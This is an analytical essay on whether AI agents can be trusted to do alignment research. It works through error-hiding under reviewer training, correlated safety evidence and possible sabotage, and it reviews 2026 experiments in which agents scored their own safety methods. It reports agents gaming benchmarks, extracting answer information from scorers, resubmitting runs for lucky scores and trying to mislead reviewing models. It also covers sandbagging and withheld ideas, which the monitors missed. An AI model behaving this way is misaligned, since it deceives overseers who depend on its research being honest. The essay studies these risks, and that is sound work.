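When companies cannot wait for the outcome, they can instead reward the AI for research that reviewers think is good. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this would make the remaining errors harder to find than those in human research, because training removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

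Suppose an agent's first hundred papers contain 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90 of them. After training, its next hundred papers contain 5 errors of the kinds reviewers catch, but still contain 10 of the kinds they miss. The research has improved, with 15 errors instead of 100, but reviewers now catch one error in three instead of nine in ten. Reviewers who find 5 errors and still believe they catch nine in ten will conclude that they probably missed one at most, when they missed 10.

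This example assumes that training doesn't affect how common the unnoticed errors are, but it could make them more common if they make a paper more impressive. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing the rhetoric of papers, but not their content, changed the scores that AI reviewers gave them. An agent trained on those scores could earn more reward without doing better science. The experiment doesn't show how easily rhetoric would sway human experts, who may look more closely at the substance.

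AI agents may also make mistakes that people would rarely make. For example, an agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model. Human reviewers may not think to check for this, though they could easily fix it once they noticed. In the long run, some alignment methods may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to rush. If an agent invents a flawed metric, all later work that tries to improve scores on it inherits the flaw.

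These reasons are not equally strong. Unfamiliar mistakes might sometimes be easier to spot because they look odd, and nobody knows yet whether humans will be able to understand the important arguments. The point about approval has stronger support, because the same process occurred in the previous section's experiments, where small models learned whatever wrong answers their graders consistently passed.

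### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its next agent is safe. Ten papers then each report evidence that is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the odds that the agent is safe double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%.

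Now suppose the papers all rely on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like people. If the theory is wrong, we assume that the ten papers say nothing about whether the agent is safe. With the results in hand, the company still sees a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. The chance that the agent is unsafe is then:

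0.9 × 1/1,025 + 0.1 × 1/2 ≈ 5.1%

That is about 50 times the first estimate. Nearly all of the risk comes from the second term, which does not shrink when more papers rely on the same theory. Ten more such papers would only reduce the total from 5.1% to 5.0%. One paper of the same strength that did not rely on the theory would reduce it to 2.6%.

A long run of favourable results can even be a reason to doubt the tests. Suppose that before any testing there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false. If it is true, 80% of safe agents and 40% of unsafe ones pass each test, which is again a ratio of 2 to 1. If it is false, every agent passes every test. Even a safe agent would pass ten working tests in a row only about 11% of the time, so after ten passes the chance that the assumption is false has risen from 10% to 67%, and the chance that the agent is unsafe is 34%.

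AI-written papers can share a weakness for several reasons. The agents have the same parameters and training data, their human reviewers may have the same biases, and the papers may use the same methods. Some of these links are hard to see, and a group of papers can be dependent even if every pair in it is independent. A company could simplify the problem by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent chose them, the company would have to trust the agent's choice.

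A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' online summary compares this to the pricing of mortgage-related securities before the 2008 financial crisis. To estimate how likely different loans were to default together, analysts had used data from a period when house prices only rose. Each model was reasonable given the available evidence, but all of them were wrong once prices fell.

Another commenter thinks that false confidence is the smaller danger. The commenter expects people to know that some AI research is bad without knowing which, and so to give all of it less weight. The main harm would then be that a huge amount of research teaches them little. That seems plausible, but it matters how people apply the discount. If the company treats each paper as evidence of 1.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, ten papers still bring the estimated risk down to 1.7%, and twenty bring it down to 0.03%. If the company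 only discounts papers one at a time, enough of them will still bring the estimate close to zero, so it also has to keep some doubt about the whole collection, like the 10% in the example.

Outcome feedback on individual papers would do little to prevent this kind of error. All ten papers might deserve their rewards, since each reported its results correctly. The mistake appears only when somebody combines those results, and nobody can safely observe the outcome that would reveal it.

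### If sabotage is possible

Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside to show that the plan could fail without it. Their conclusion is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any research agent having bad intentions. But anyone carrying out the plan would soon have to consider sabotage. Each agent is supposed to be trustworthy because the previous assessment found that it wasn't scheming, so one mistaken assessment could put a scheming agent to work on the next assessment.

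According to Carlsmith, if an AI might be scheming, its success in other fields is less reassuring, because it could do excellent work in biology and still choose to do poor alignment research. The standard for judging research also rises, since reviewers have to guard against deliberate flaws as well as honest mistakes. Even a perfect grader would not be enough, because an AI could withhold its best ideas, and withheld ideas can't be graded or reinforced in training.

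Sabotage could also make shared weaknesses more harmful. In the ten-paper example, there was a 10% chance that the papers' common assumption was false, which would make them uninformative. If there were instead a 10% chance that the agents were deliberately calling an unsafe successor safe, the risk would be about 10% rather than 5%, because the successor would certainly be unsafe if they were doing so.

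### What experiments and proofs can settle

Carlsmith is more hopeful about the field as a whole. He thinks sciences like physics and biology have succeeded mainly because scientists can check their ideas with experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Progress tends to be slower in fields where these methods are less available. Neuroscientists, for instance, have limited access to the living brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

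By this standard, Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is in a good position. In one study he cites, researchers traced the internal steps by which a model worked backwards to a false answer, then checked that altering those internal features had the expected effects. Neuroscientists can seldom do anything comparable. In another, researchers tested whether different auditing techniques could uncover a hidden objective in a language model. Researchers can make progress on such work without reducing it to a single number, by proposing different explanations of a result, deriving predictions from each and running another experiment.

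His conceptual category is narrower than its name suggests, because it depends on how people can check the work, not on how abstract the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. The category includes early proposals for supervising AI through debate, attempts to define agency, analyses of how future systems might go wrong, and overall safety strategies. Research can also leave the category. As models improved, researchers could test some earlier theories about how an AI might deceive its developers.

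Carlsmith's argument succeeds for claims about existing models. If an agent reports that a training method makes a particular model less deceptive on a range of tasks, other agents can repeat the experiment, vary it and look for exceptions, often within days. A company could base rewards on the results of these tests, but it would still need people to decide which exceptions mattered. In a reply to comments on his essay, Carlsmith agrees that researchers have to understand what they are trying to measure well enough to notice when one measurement captures it better than another, but he thinks rich experimental feedback helps them do this.

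The argument is weaker for claims about a system when nobody has been able to test its dangerous behaviour. Carlsmith grants that any safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues largely agree with him on this, but they differ more over how far testable work can make up for work that can't be tested. Carlsmith expects it to help a great deal, and is cautiously optimistic that people can build AIs as good at alignment research as top human experts without major conceptual advances.

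An engineer who verifies robots and similar systems gives another reason to think the unobservable part may be smaller than it looks. In a comment to Bowkis and colleagues, the engineer notes that the field has methods for measuring how many of the relevant situations a set of tests covers, and for finding kinds of situation the testers overlooked. These methods could replace some broad judgements with measurements. The engineer concedes that they cannot prove the tests cover everything, and expects the greatest difficulty to remain where a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

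### Judging research and producing it

If judging research is much easier than producing it, people might be able to supervise AI researchers without waiting for outcomes. Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging is easier than producing in many areas of life. For example, spectators can see who is winning a football match they could never play in, and customers can compare smartphones they could never build. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* extends the claim to academic research, including alignment research.

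Leike's best evidence about research comes from the machine learning conference NeurIPS. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because most papers at such conferences are rejected. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them. Reviewers clearly detect something, but their agreement is only about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect. Agreement also doesn't show that they were right, since two committees with the same blind spot would make the same mistake.

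Leike acknowledges that the principle has exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements, for example, often cannot tell whether a product works or even what is in it, and the market is full of poor products. He also says that judging may be much harder when someone has designed the work to mislead, or when reviewers cannot use feedback from the real world. Reviewers who suspect a program is dangerous have to judge it without running it, and writing a new one might be easier.

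The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to the general principle in a 2022 online discussion of Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He argued that when people select research because it looks good to reviewers, they also select for research that fools reviewers. Of all the ten-page documents that would look like good alignment proposals, he expected only a tiny fraction to be good, because being good is a complicated extra requirement. Another participant illustrated the idea by supposing that 2<sup>200</sup> possible proposals look promising and 2<sup>100</sup> of them are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have about a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of being correct.

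Christiano, who proposed the low-stakes argument, replied that this would also apply to people. If it were right, almost everything human researchers wrote about alignment would be persuasive and wrong, which he considered only partly true. Wentworth answered that human researchers can observe their own thinking, so they have reasons to trust a proposal besides how it looks. Carlsmith makes a related point about a police investigator who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent. This is sensible if the suspect is an ordinary person, who would struggle to invent such a story, but it would be a mistake if the suspect were a superintelligence.

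The counting argument shows that selecting for appearance alone cannot turn promising proposals into correct ones. It doesn't show that AI-written proposals will usually be wrong, because an AI doesn't choose at random from everything that looks good. The AI learns from human research, and it may run experiments that rule out bad ideas. An agent that mostly imitates careful researchers should also be less likely to fool reviewers than one trained for thousands of rounds to please them.

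The amount of time reviewers have may be equally important. Christiano thought that fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that for many kinds of work this quickly reverses when the evaluation is long, especially if well-informed critics point out flaws. The need for long evaluations is a serious problem for training, which requires many scores. If a careful evaluation takes an expert a week, 5,000 of them would take about 100 years of expert time. A company would probably use short evaluations for most training and save long ones for occasional checks and important decisions.

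Leike distinguished two versions of his claim in the 2022 discussion. The strong version is that people can avoid accepting any bad proposals. They might reject some good ones, but this matters less because an AI can produce more. Leike thought the strong version was probably false. He was more confident in the weaker version, that people with AI assistance would be better at judging proposals than at writing them. The weaker version is easier to believe because an assistant can point to a specific flaw, which people can often confirm even if they would never have found it. But a safety assessment has to show that no serious flaw remains, and confirming individual flaws, however many, doesn't establish that.

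Leike also argued that if people can't recognise good alignment research, human researchers have a problem too, because someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. This is a fair challenge to relying on human research alone, but it doesn't show that people can recognise good research, and some participants worried that they would be too easily convinced. One compared the problem to designing the encryption standard AES. Cryptographers may have spent far more effort learning to recognise a secure cipher, by discovering the attacks it must resist, than designing AES itself. Christiano maintained that recognising a good cipher is still clearly easier than inventing one. Both points can be true, because comparing the time needed to write and review a paper leaves out the years researchers spent learning what to look for.

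In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth writes that if he shared what he takes to be Christiano's view, that checking solutions is generally easy, he would expect delegation to work in a deep and general sense. On conceptual questions, experience has taught people less about what to look for, so judging an answer may be only slightly easier than producing one. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Joshua Clymer recalls that people in 2021 were unsure whether Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky was right about how abruptly AI would advance. He suggests that reading AI-written research could be like following that debate, because the reader would find reasonable points throughout but couldn't tell which were correct.

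## Experiments in which safety research could be scored within hours

Alignment research is much easier to judge if a computer can score the result. In two experiments from 2026, Anthropic and members of its fellowship programme gave groups of AI agents an alignment problem and a way to score their attempts. A typical attempt took an hour or two, so the agents could quickly see how well it worked and try again. Bowkis and colleagues would call these scores proxies, but the experiments are still the strongest evidence against the view that results in alignment research come too late to be useful.

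### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model using only the judgements of a less capable one. The less capable model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

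In the main task, a model sees two chatbot replies and has to pick the better one. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The teacher often picked wrongly, and a student that copies its teacher also copies the teacher's mistakes, so the agents had to find a training method that kept the useful part of the teacher's labels and discarded the rest.

The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

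PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on the true labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if trained on the true labels. A method that brings the student to 75% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

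The agents worked many more hours than the researchers. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would spend 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also adapting known methods, whereas the agents were free to invent new ones. The figures show that a company can buy a lot of progress on this kind of problem for the price of a few weeks of a researcher's time, but because of these differences they don't show that an agent is a better researcher than a person.

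Many of the agents' methods were simple enough to explain in a sentence or two. One method checked whether examples that the student model represented similarly had the same label from the teacher. It then trained the student only on the half of the examples whose labels did best on checks of this kind, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues, who include Jan Leike, say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than thinking of them would have. This supports Leike's claim that judging research is easier than producing it, but only for research that has already been filtered by a score.

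The agents did best when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking at the student's internal activity. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, agents without such suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

### Using the methods elsewhere

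The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of how well the method works. The agents never saw the test labels, but they could request a score as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on that particular test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of the development data.

A better test is whether a method works on a task the agents were not optimising for. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematics answers and computer programs, changing only the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was about twice the best the researchers had achieved by hand. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

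The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the technical report, this method had scored 0.78, so the test is not evidence about the one that scored 0.97, although Anthropic's summary describes it as a test of the agents' most effective method. The researchers suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's own preferences was too crude. One failure of one method is weak evidence about the whole approach, but it is consistent with the coding result. Wen and colleagues conclude from both results that agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

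Agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some found regularities in the mathematics and coding data that revealed many of the right answers, so they no longer needed the teacher. Others selected training runs that had scored well by luck, or extracted information about the answers from the scoring system. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

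The usual protection against such shortcuts is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source or of a different difficulty. In mathematics and coding, some of the shortcuts passed this test too. This can happen whenever both datasets contain the same regularity, in which case a larger test set of the same kind will not help. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, as they did when they applied methods from chat to mathematics and coding.

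Even with better datasets, calculating a PGR would require the true labels, which the researchers had because they chose tasks with known answers. In the situation the experiment is meant to represent, people cannot reliably supply these labels, so nobody could calculate the score. A company would have to develop a method on tasks with known answers and trust it to work on the others. Wen and colleagues hope that a sufficiently general method would allow this, and that companies could then use it to train agents on fuzzy research tasks. But the best method scored 0.94 on one new task and 0.47 on another, and without the true labels a company could not tell which result it was getting.

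### Ten measurable faults

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes the second experiment, which was closer to the everyday work of making a model safer. It covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), leaking private information and following instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to improve a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could see one another's results on a leaderboard. Before each attempt, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and another model checked that the code matched the description and broke no rules.

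Each fault had between three and five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

For example, if a model answers honestly in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the training has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so one low share lowers it sharply. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third scores 19%, whereas the ordinary average is 54%. If a method makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks, it scores zero.

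By this measure, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic's summary. The researchers had kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents, and on all ten, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model. The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. Finally, they ran Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke the fault and a judge scores the conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault. Petri is the cleanest of these checks because the researchers had not used it to choose anything, whereas they had used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to examine further.

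These results are considerably better than the transfer results from the first experiment. One likely reason is that the agents had to improve several different benchmarks at once. When the researchers gave a team only one benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

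The researchers repeated this with three larger teams working on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, and in two of the three the typical agent closed about 70% or more of the gap. But when the researchers tested each team's winner on three unseen benchmarks, the average change was close to zero. Each team had fast and plentiful feedback, but only on one benchmark, and it learned to do well on that benchmark.

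Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. For two faults, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, using Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7, so the winner was no better than the middle one given the margin of error. A method from the bottom scored 8.1, worse than no training, even though its benchmark score was slightly positive. The pattern was similar on hidden instructions, where the middle method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5 and the winner lowered it to 2.1.

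Chen and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The benchmarks may be unable to measure further improvement, or small models with half an hour of training may already have been about as safe as they could get. Or the gains may have continued, but too slowly to detect with four methods per fault. Under any of these explanations, moving up to the middle of the leaderboard was useful, but it's unclear how much the agents achieved by going from there to the top.

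### Side effects that the score leaves out

The easiest way to make a model look safe is to make it refuse more requests, so the researchers rejected methods that damaged its other abilities. They tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions. A method failed only if a score dropped by more than chance could explain, which with 200 or 300 questions per test meant about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain all ten. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in the models' abilities but doesn't establish that those abilities are unchanged.

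In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the agents tried to fix ten faults at once, and the researchers added a check to reject models that refused harmless requests. The check contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. The best model that passed had a safety score of 22, while the highest-scoring rejected model reached 48, so without the check the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful. The researchers added it because they expected this problem, but they could not add checks for side effects that nobody had thought of.

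In another test, closer to what companies want to do, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calculates that this was roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production alignment training.

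The comparison is less favourable to the agent than it looks. The production training has to address many more problems than the ten in the audit. The agent had also optimised its score on Petri, so the audit was no longer the independent test it had been for the small models. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that a commercial model usually goes through. Still, in under three days a weaker model had produced a large, measurable improvement in a stronger one on faults that companies care about.

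### The comparison with 28 researchers

The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had published on at least one of the faults, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

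For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average for the best method from each of several runs, but the 20% is the average for all the ideas that six people submitted. Anthropic also compares the best from each side, and the agents' method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Even in that comparison, the researchers and the agents worked under different conditions. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea, which somebody else then implemented. They never saw a result, so they could not correct anything. The agents produced around 150 scored methods per fault and adjusted each one based on earlier results. At that pace they would have made about 20 attempts in 6.4 hours, whereas people submitted about four ideas per fault. The scoring rule made this difference matter more,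 because an idea that helped on two benchmarks and slightly hurt a third scored zero. A person who could see that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison either. They take it as support for a division of work in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. The difference in cost also supports this division. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding computing power for its experiments, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. So the agents' advantage seems to come mainly from trying many things quickly, and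 ideas from experienced people added little once the agents could do that.

### The best of 150 noisy scores

The agents' best score is also too high because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and random error gives each measured score a standard deviation of about 2 points. The highest of 150 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the middle, so the top method will look about 5 points better than average even though it isn't better. If it were tested again on new data, its expected advantage would be zero.

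This bias grows slowly with the number of attempts. If each method's score had a standard error of 2 points, the bias would be about 3 points with 10 methods and nearly 7 with 1,500. An error of that size is plausible because the benchmarks averaged around 200 examples. A score near 50% on 200 yes-or-no questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and averaging three such scores reduces it to about 2. Methods tested on the same questions share some of their error, which makes the bias smaller.

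The bias also shrinks when the methods differ in true quality. If their true quality varies by 10 points and the error is still 2 points, luck accounts for only about 1 point of the winner's score, so it can't explain how the agents closed most of the gap on deception. The bias matters more late in a run, when agents are comparing small variations on a method that already works, and it may partly explain why the top of the leaderboard was no safer than the middle.

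A monitoring model read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents had made training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers reported none of the flagged attempts as a best method. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor was also looking for dishonest ways of raising a score, so it would not have detected an agent that was making less effort than it could.

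Feedback can remain useful even when an agent is rewarded for its best score and so has a reason to make many attempts, good or not. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude agents eight machine learning tasks and let them check their results against the same validation data for up to several hundred rounds. When the agents were given a neutral instruction to try different approaches, their scores on this data stayed close to their scores on data they had never used.

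The agents did at least as well when the only feedback was whether an attempt had beaten the best one so far. This makes it possible to calculate how far luck could have misled them. If an agent makes 50 attempts and improves seven times, and the first attempt always counts as an improvement, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers. Each sequence leads to one final model. With N sequences, n validation examples and an allowed probability of error δ, the gap between the measured and true accuracy is at most:

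√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

Bertran and colleagues divide a total error probability of 5% equally among the seven improvements, so δ is about 0.007. With 5,000 validation examples, the gap is then at most 4.7 points. With 200 examples, the size of a typical benchmark in the alignment study, the limit rises to 23 points, which would be almost no protection. The formula describes a worst case, and real errors are usually much smaller, but it shows why benchmark size matters when agents use a benchmark repeatedly.

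The agents behaved very differently when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of the 102 cases where an agent set a new record, its validation score was more than 10% better than its score on unseen data. To detect this, the researchers summarised each method in at most 128 tokens and asked a new agent to reproduce it without the validation data. The new agent failed in all 38 of these cases and in only 6 of the other 64. A genuine improvement can usually be described briefly, but an advantage that depends on particular validation examples disappears without them.

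Better scoring can also improve the research. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents for data science competitions. When the agents calculated their own scores and could change how they split the data, their results peaked early and then got worse. When the system instead scored every attempt on a fixed, hidden set of data, the results kept improving, and the agents ranked 13 percentile points higher after 24 hours and 18 points higher after 72. The paper concludes that the agents had mostly been following lucky scores and bugs, whereas earlier researchers had attributed the decline to overfitting. A company that can score alignment research quickly could use all of these protections, since each requires only more data or more runs.

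### Training a model on the results of its experiments

The agents in the two Anthropic experiments used their scores to decide what to try next, but nobody used the scores to update the agents' parameters. Section one described that kind of training, and the hope that outcome feedback will train away degraded work depends on it. The best evidence about it comes from research on making AI more capable.

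In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns research ideas written in ordinary language into code and runs the experiments. They applied it to two problems with clear scores: training a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes, and improving a reinforcement learning method for teaching a model mathematics.

First they used the scores to guide a search, much as the Anthropic agents had done. A model proposed a batch of ideas, received their scores and proposed new ones. Within ten rounds, the search found a method that raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem reached 68.8%. On the other problem, the search cut the time needed to reach a target from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took only 2.1 minutes.

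Then they trained a model with 30 billion parameters to propose better ideas, using the result of each experiment as the reward. On the mathematics problem, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of 256 ideas each, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the language model problem, versions of two simple code changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of the 128 after 68 rounds.

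The reward explains much of this. An idea earned nothing if the system couldn't get its code to run, and the ideas the model had thought about longest failed most often. The model could therefore raise its average by thinking less and proposing something simple that was sure to run, and it learned to avoid failure more than to do good research. Even after training, its average reward of 0.343 was lower than the 0.48 the unmodified code would have earned, partly because failed ideas counted as zero.

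This resembles the degraded work described in section one, although nobody would call it sabotage. A model that withheld its most ambitious ideas and offered safe ones would have done well under this reward. The feedback was quick, automatic and accurate about each experiment. There was also plenty of it, from about 8,700 experiments (68 rounds of 128 ideas), most of which used eight processors for up to 25 minutes. The problem was that the algorithm rewarded a good average when Si and colleagues wanted one excellent idea.

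Si and colleagues used one standard algorithm with one model, so their result is a warning about that method and doesn't show that every way of training on outcomes would fail. They suggest that the algorithm gave the model too little incentive to explore, and a different one might do better. They briefly tried rewarding longer thinking and penalising similar ideas, but stopped when they saw no clear early gains. They also didn't test whether the winning ideas worked on larger models or other data.

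The agents in the other experiments converged on similar ideas even without training. In the study of ten faults, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This didn't seem to hurt the scores, which kept rising as the agents refined their methods. The time limit also influenced what the agents tried. They rarely used reinforcement learning because each attempt had only one processor and about half an hour. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and Chen and colleagues worry that progress on these will be slower.

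### A benchmark for safety research

If fast scoring works this well on some problems, one response is to create more such problems. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a large benchmark of many safety research tasks with numerical results. Possible tasks include finding a hidden objective in a model, making a model resist jailbreaks and improving the training of small models. Narrower benchmarks already exist, such as *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on research with sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into simpler features.

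Such a benchmark would help reveal degraded work on the tasks it contained. If a new model is better than its predecessor at every other kind of research but worse at these tasks, the company has a reason to investigate. Experiments this fast would also let a company collect enough results in days to notice a modest difference between two agents, based on the calculation in section two. frmsaul adds that companies might compete to lead the ranking, which would give them a commercial reason to improve their models' safety research.

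A high score would be less informative about an agent's other work. The agent could do well on tasks that resemble the benchmark and badly on others, either because it had learned to recognise benchmark-like tasks or because it had been trained only on research that produces a numerical score. frmsaul accepts that some questions are hard to score this way, including whether a safety technique will still work on more capable models, and that people would still have to decide which scores are worth improving.

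Wen and colleagues reach a similar view from their own results, and expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing good evaluations. Chen and colleagues first wrote that in their experiment "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked, but later changed this to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The later wording is more accurate, because people had to specify the benchmarks. For each one, the researchers had read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that it measured the fault. The agents could then test 150 methods in two days, but every score depended on the researchers' judgement that the benchmarks measured the right thing, and running more experiments would not have shown whether they did.

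## Experiments on judging research before its results are in

Before a piece of research can be scored, a company can ask a researcher for an opinion on the proposal, which takes minutes, or ask a model, which takes seconds. Using these opinions as the reward would remove the wait for results, but how well it worked would depend on how often the judges were right. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this, or something close to it.

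### How far safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model prefers the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers. The team began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to research fellows for projects lasting about four months. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals, and the team added some of its own. One question was what research would help when defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) do well on benchmarks but fail in use. The team kept 45 questions, and Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each. The judges therefore saw only AI-written proposals, which a company automating its research would also have to grade.

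Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. For each question, four of them scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The two pairs had not spoken to each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

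Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time on judgements in which a researcher had strong confidence. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons involved such confidence, and agreement on confident judgements was already 59% before the discussions. With samples this small, the rise from 59% to 68% could easily be chance. The procedure seems to have worked mainly by identifying a minority of comparisons on which people agree.

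For the final benchmark, the team kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals in a pair could address different questions. The team limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one popular proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The benchmark treats that one researcher's preference as the right answer for each pair.

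To estimate how well people judge these pairs, Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from a researcher in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. The result matched the label in 77% of the 85 pairs they could check. It matched in 83% of pairs when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 of those. Both figures describe clear-cut cases. A company that needed a verdict on every proposal would also have to grade the unclear ones, on which these researchers agreed about as often as would be expected by chance.

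The labels also took a long time to produce. Four researchers spent two and a half hours on each group of five questions, which comes to 90 hours for 92 pairs, or about an hour per usable label.

### A score of 60%

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the worst scored about 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

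A model that guessed would get 46 of the 92 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of:

√(92 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.8

The paper describes Fable 5 as narrowly above chance. Its rounded score of 60% is 55.2 pairs, which is 9.2 more than guessing would get on average, or 1.92 standard deviations. That is just below the two or so that researchers usually want before they rule out luck. Fable 5's score was also the best of many. If 19 people tossed coins for every pair, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them got 55 or more right.

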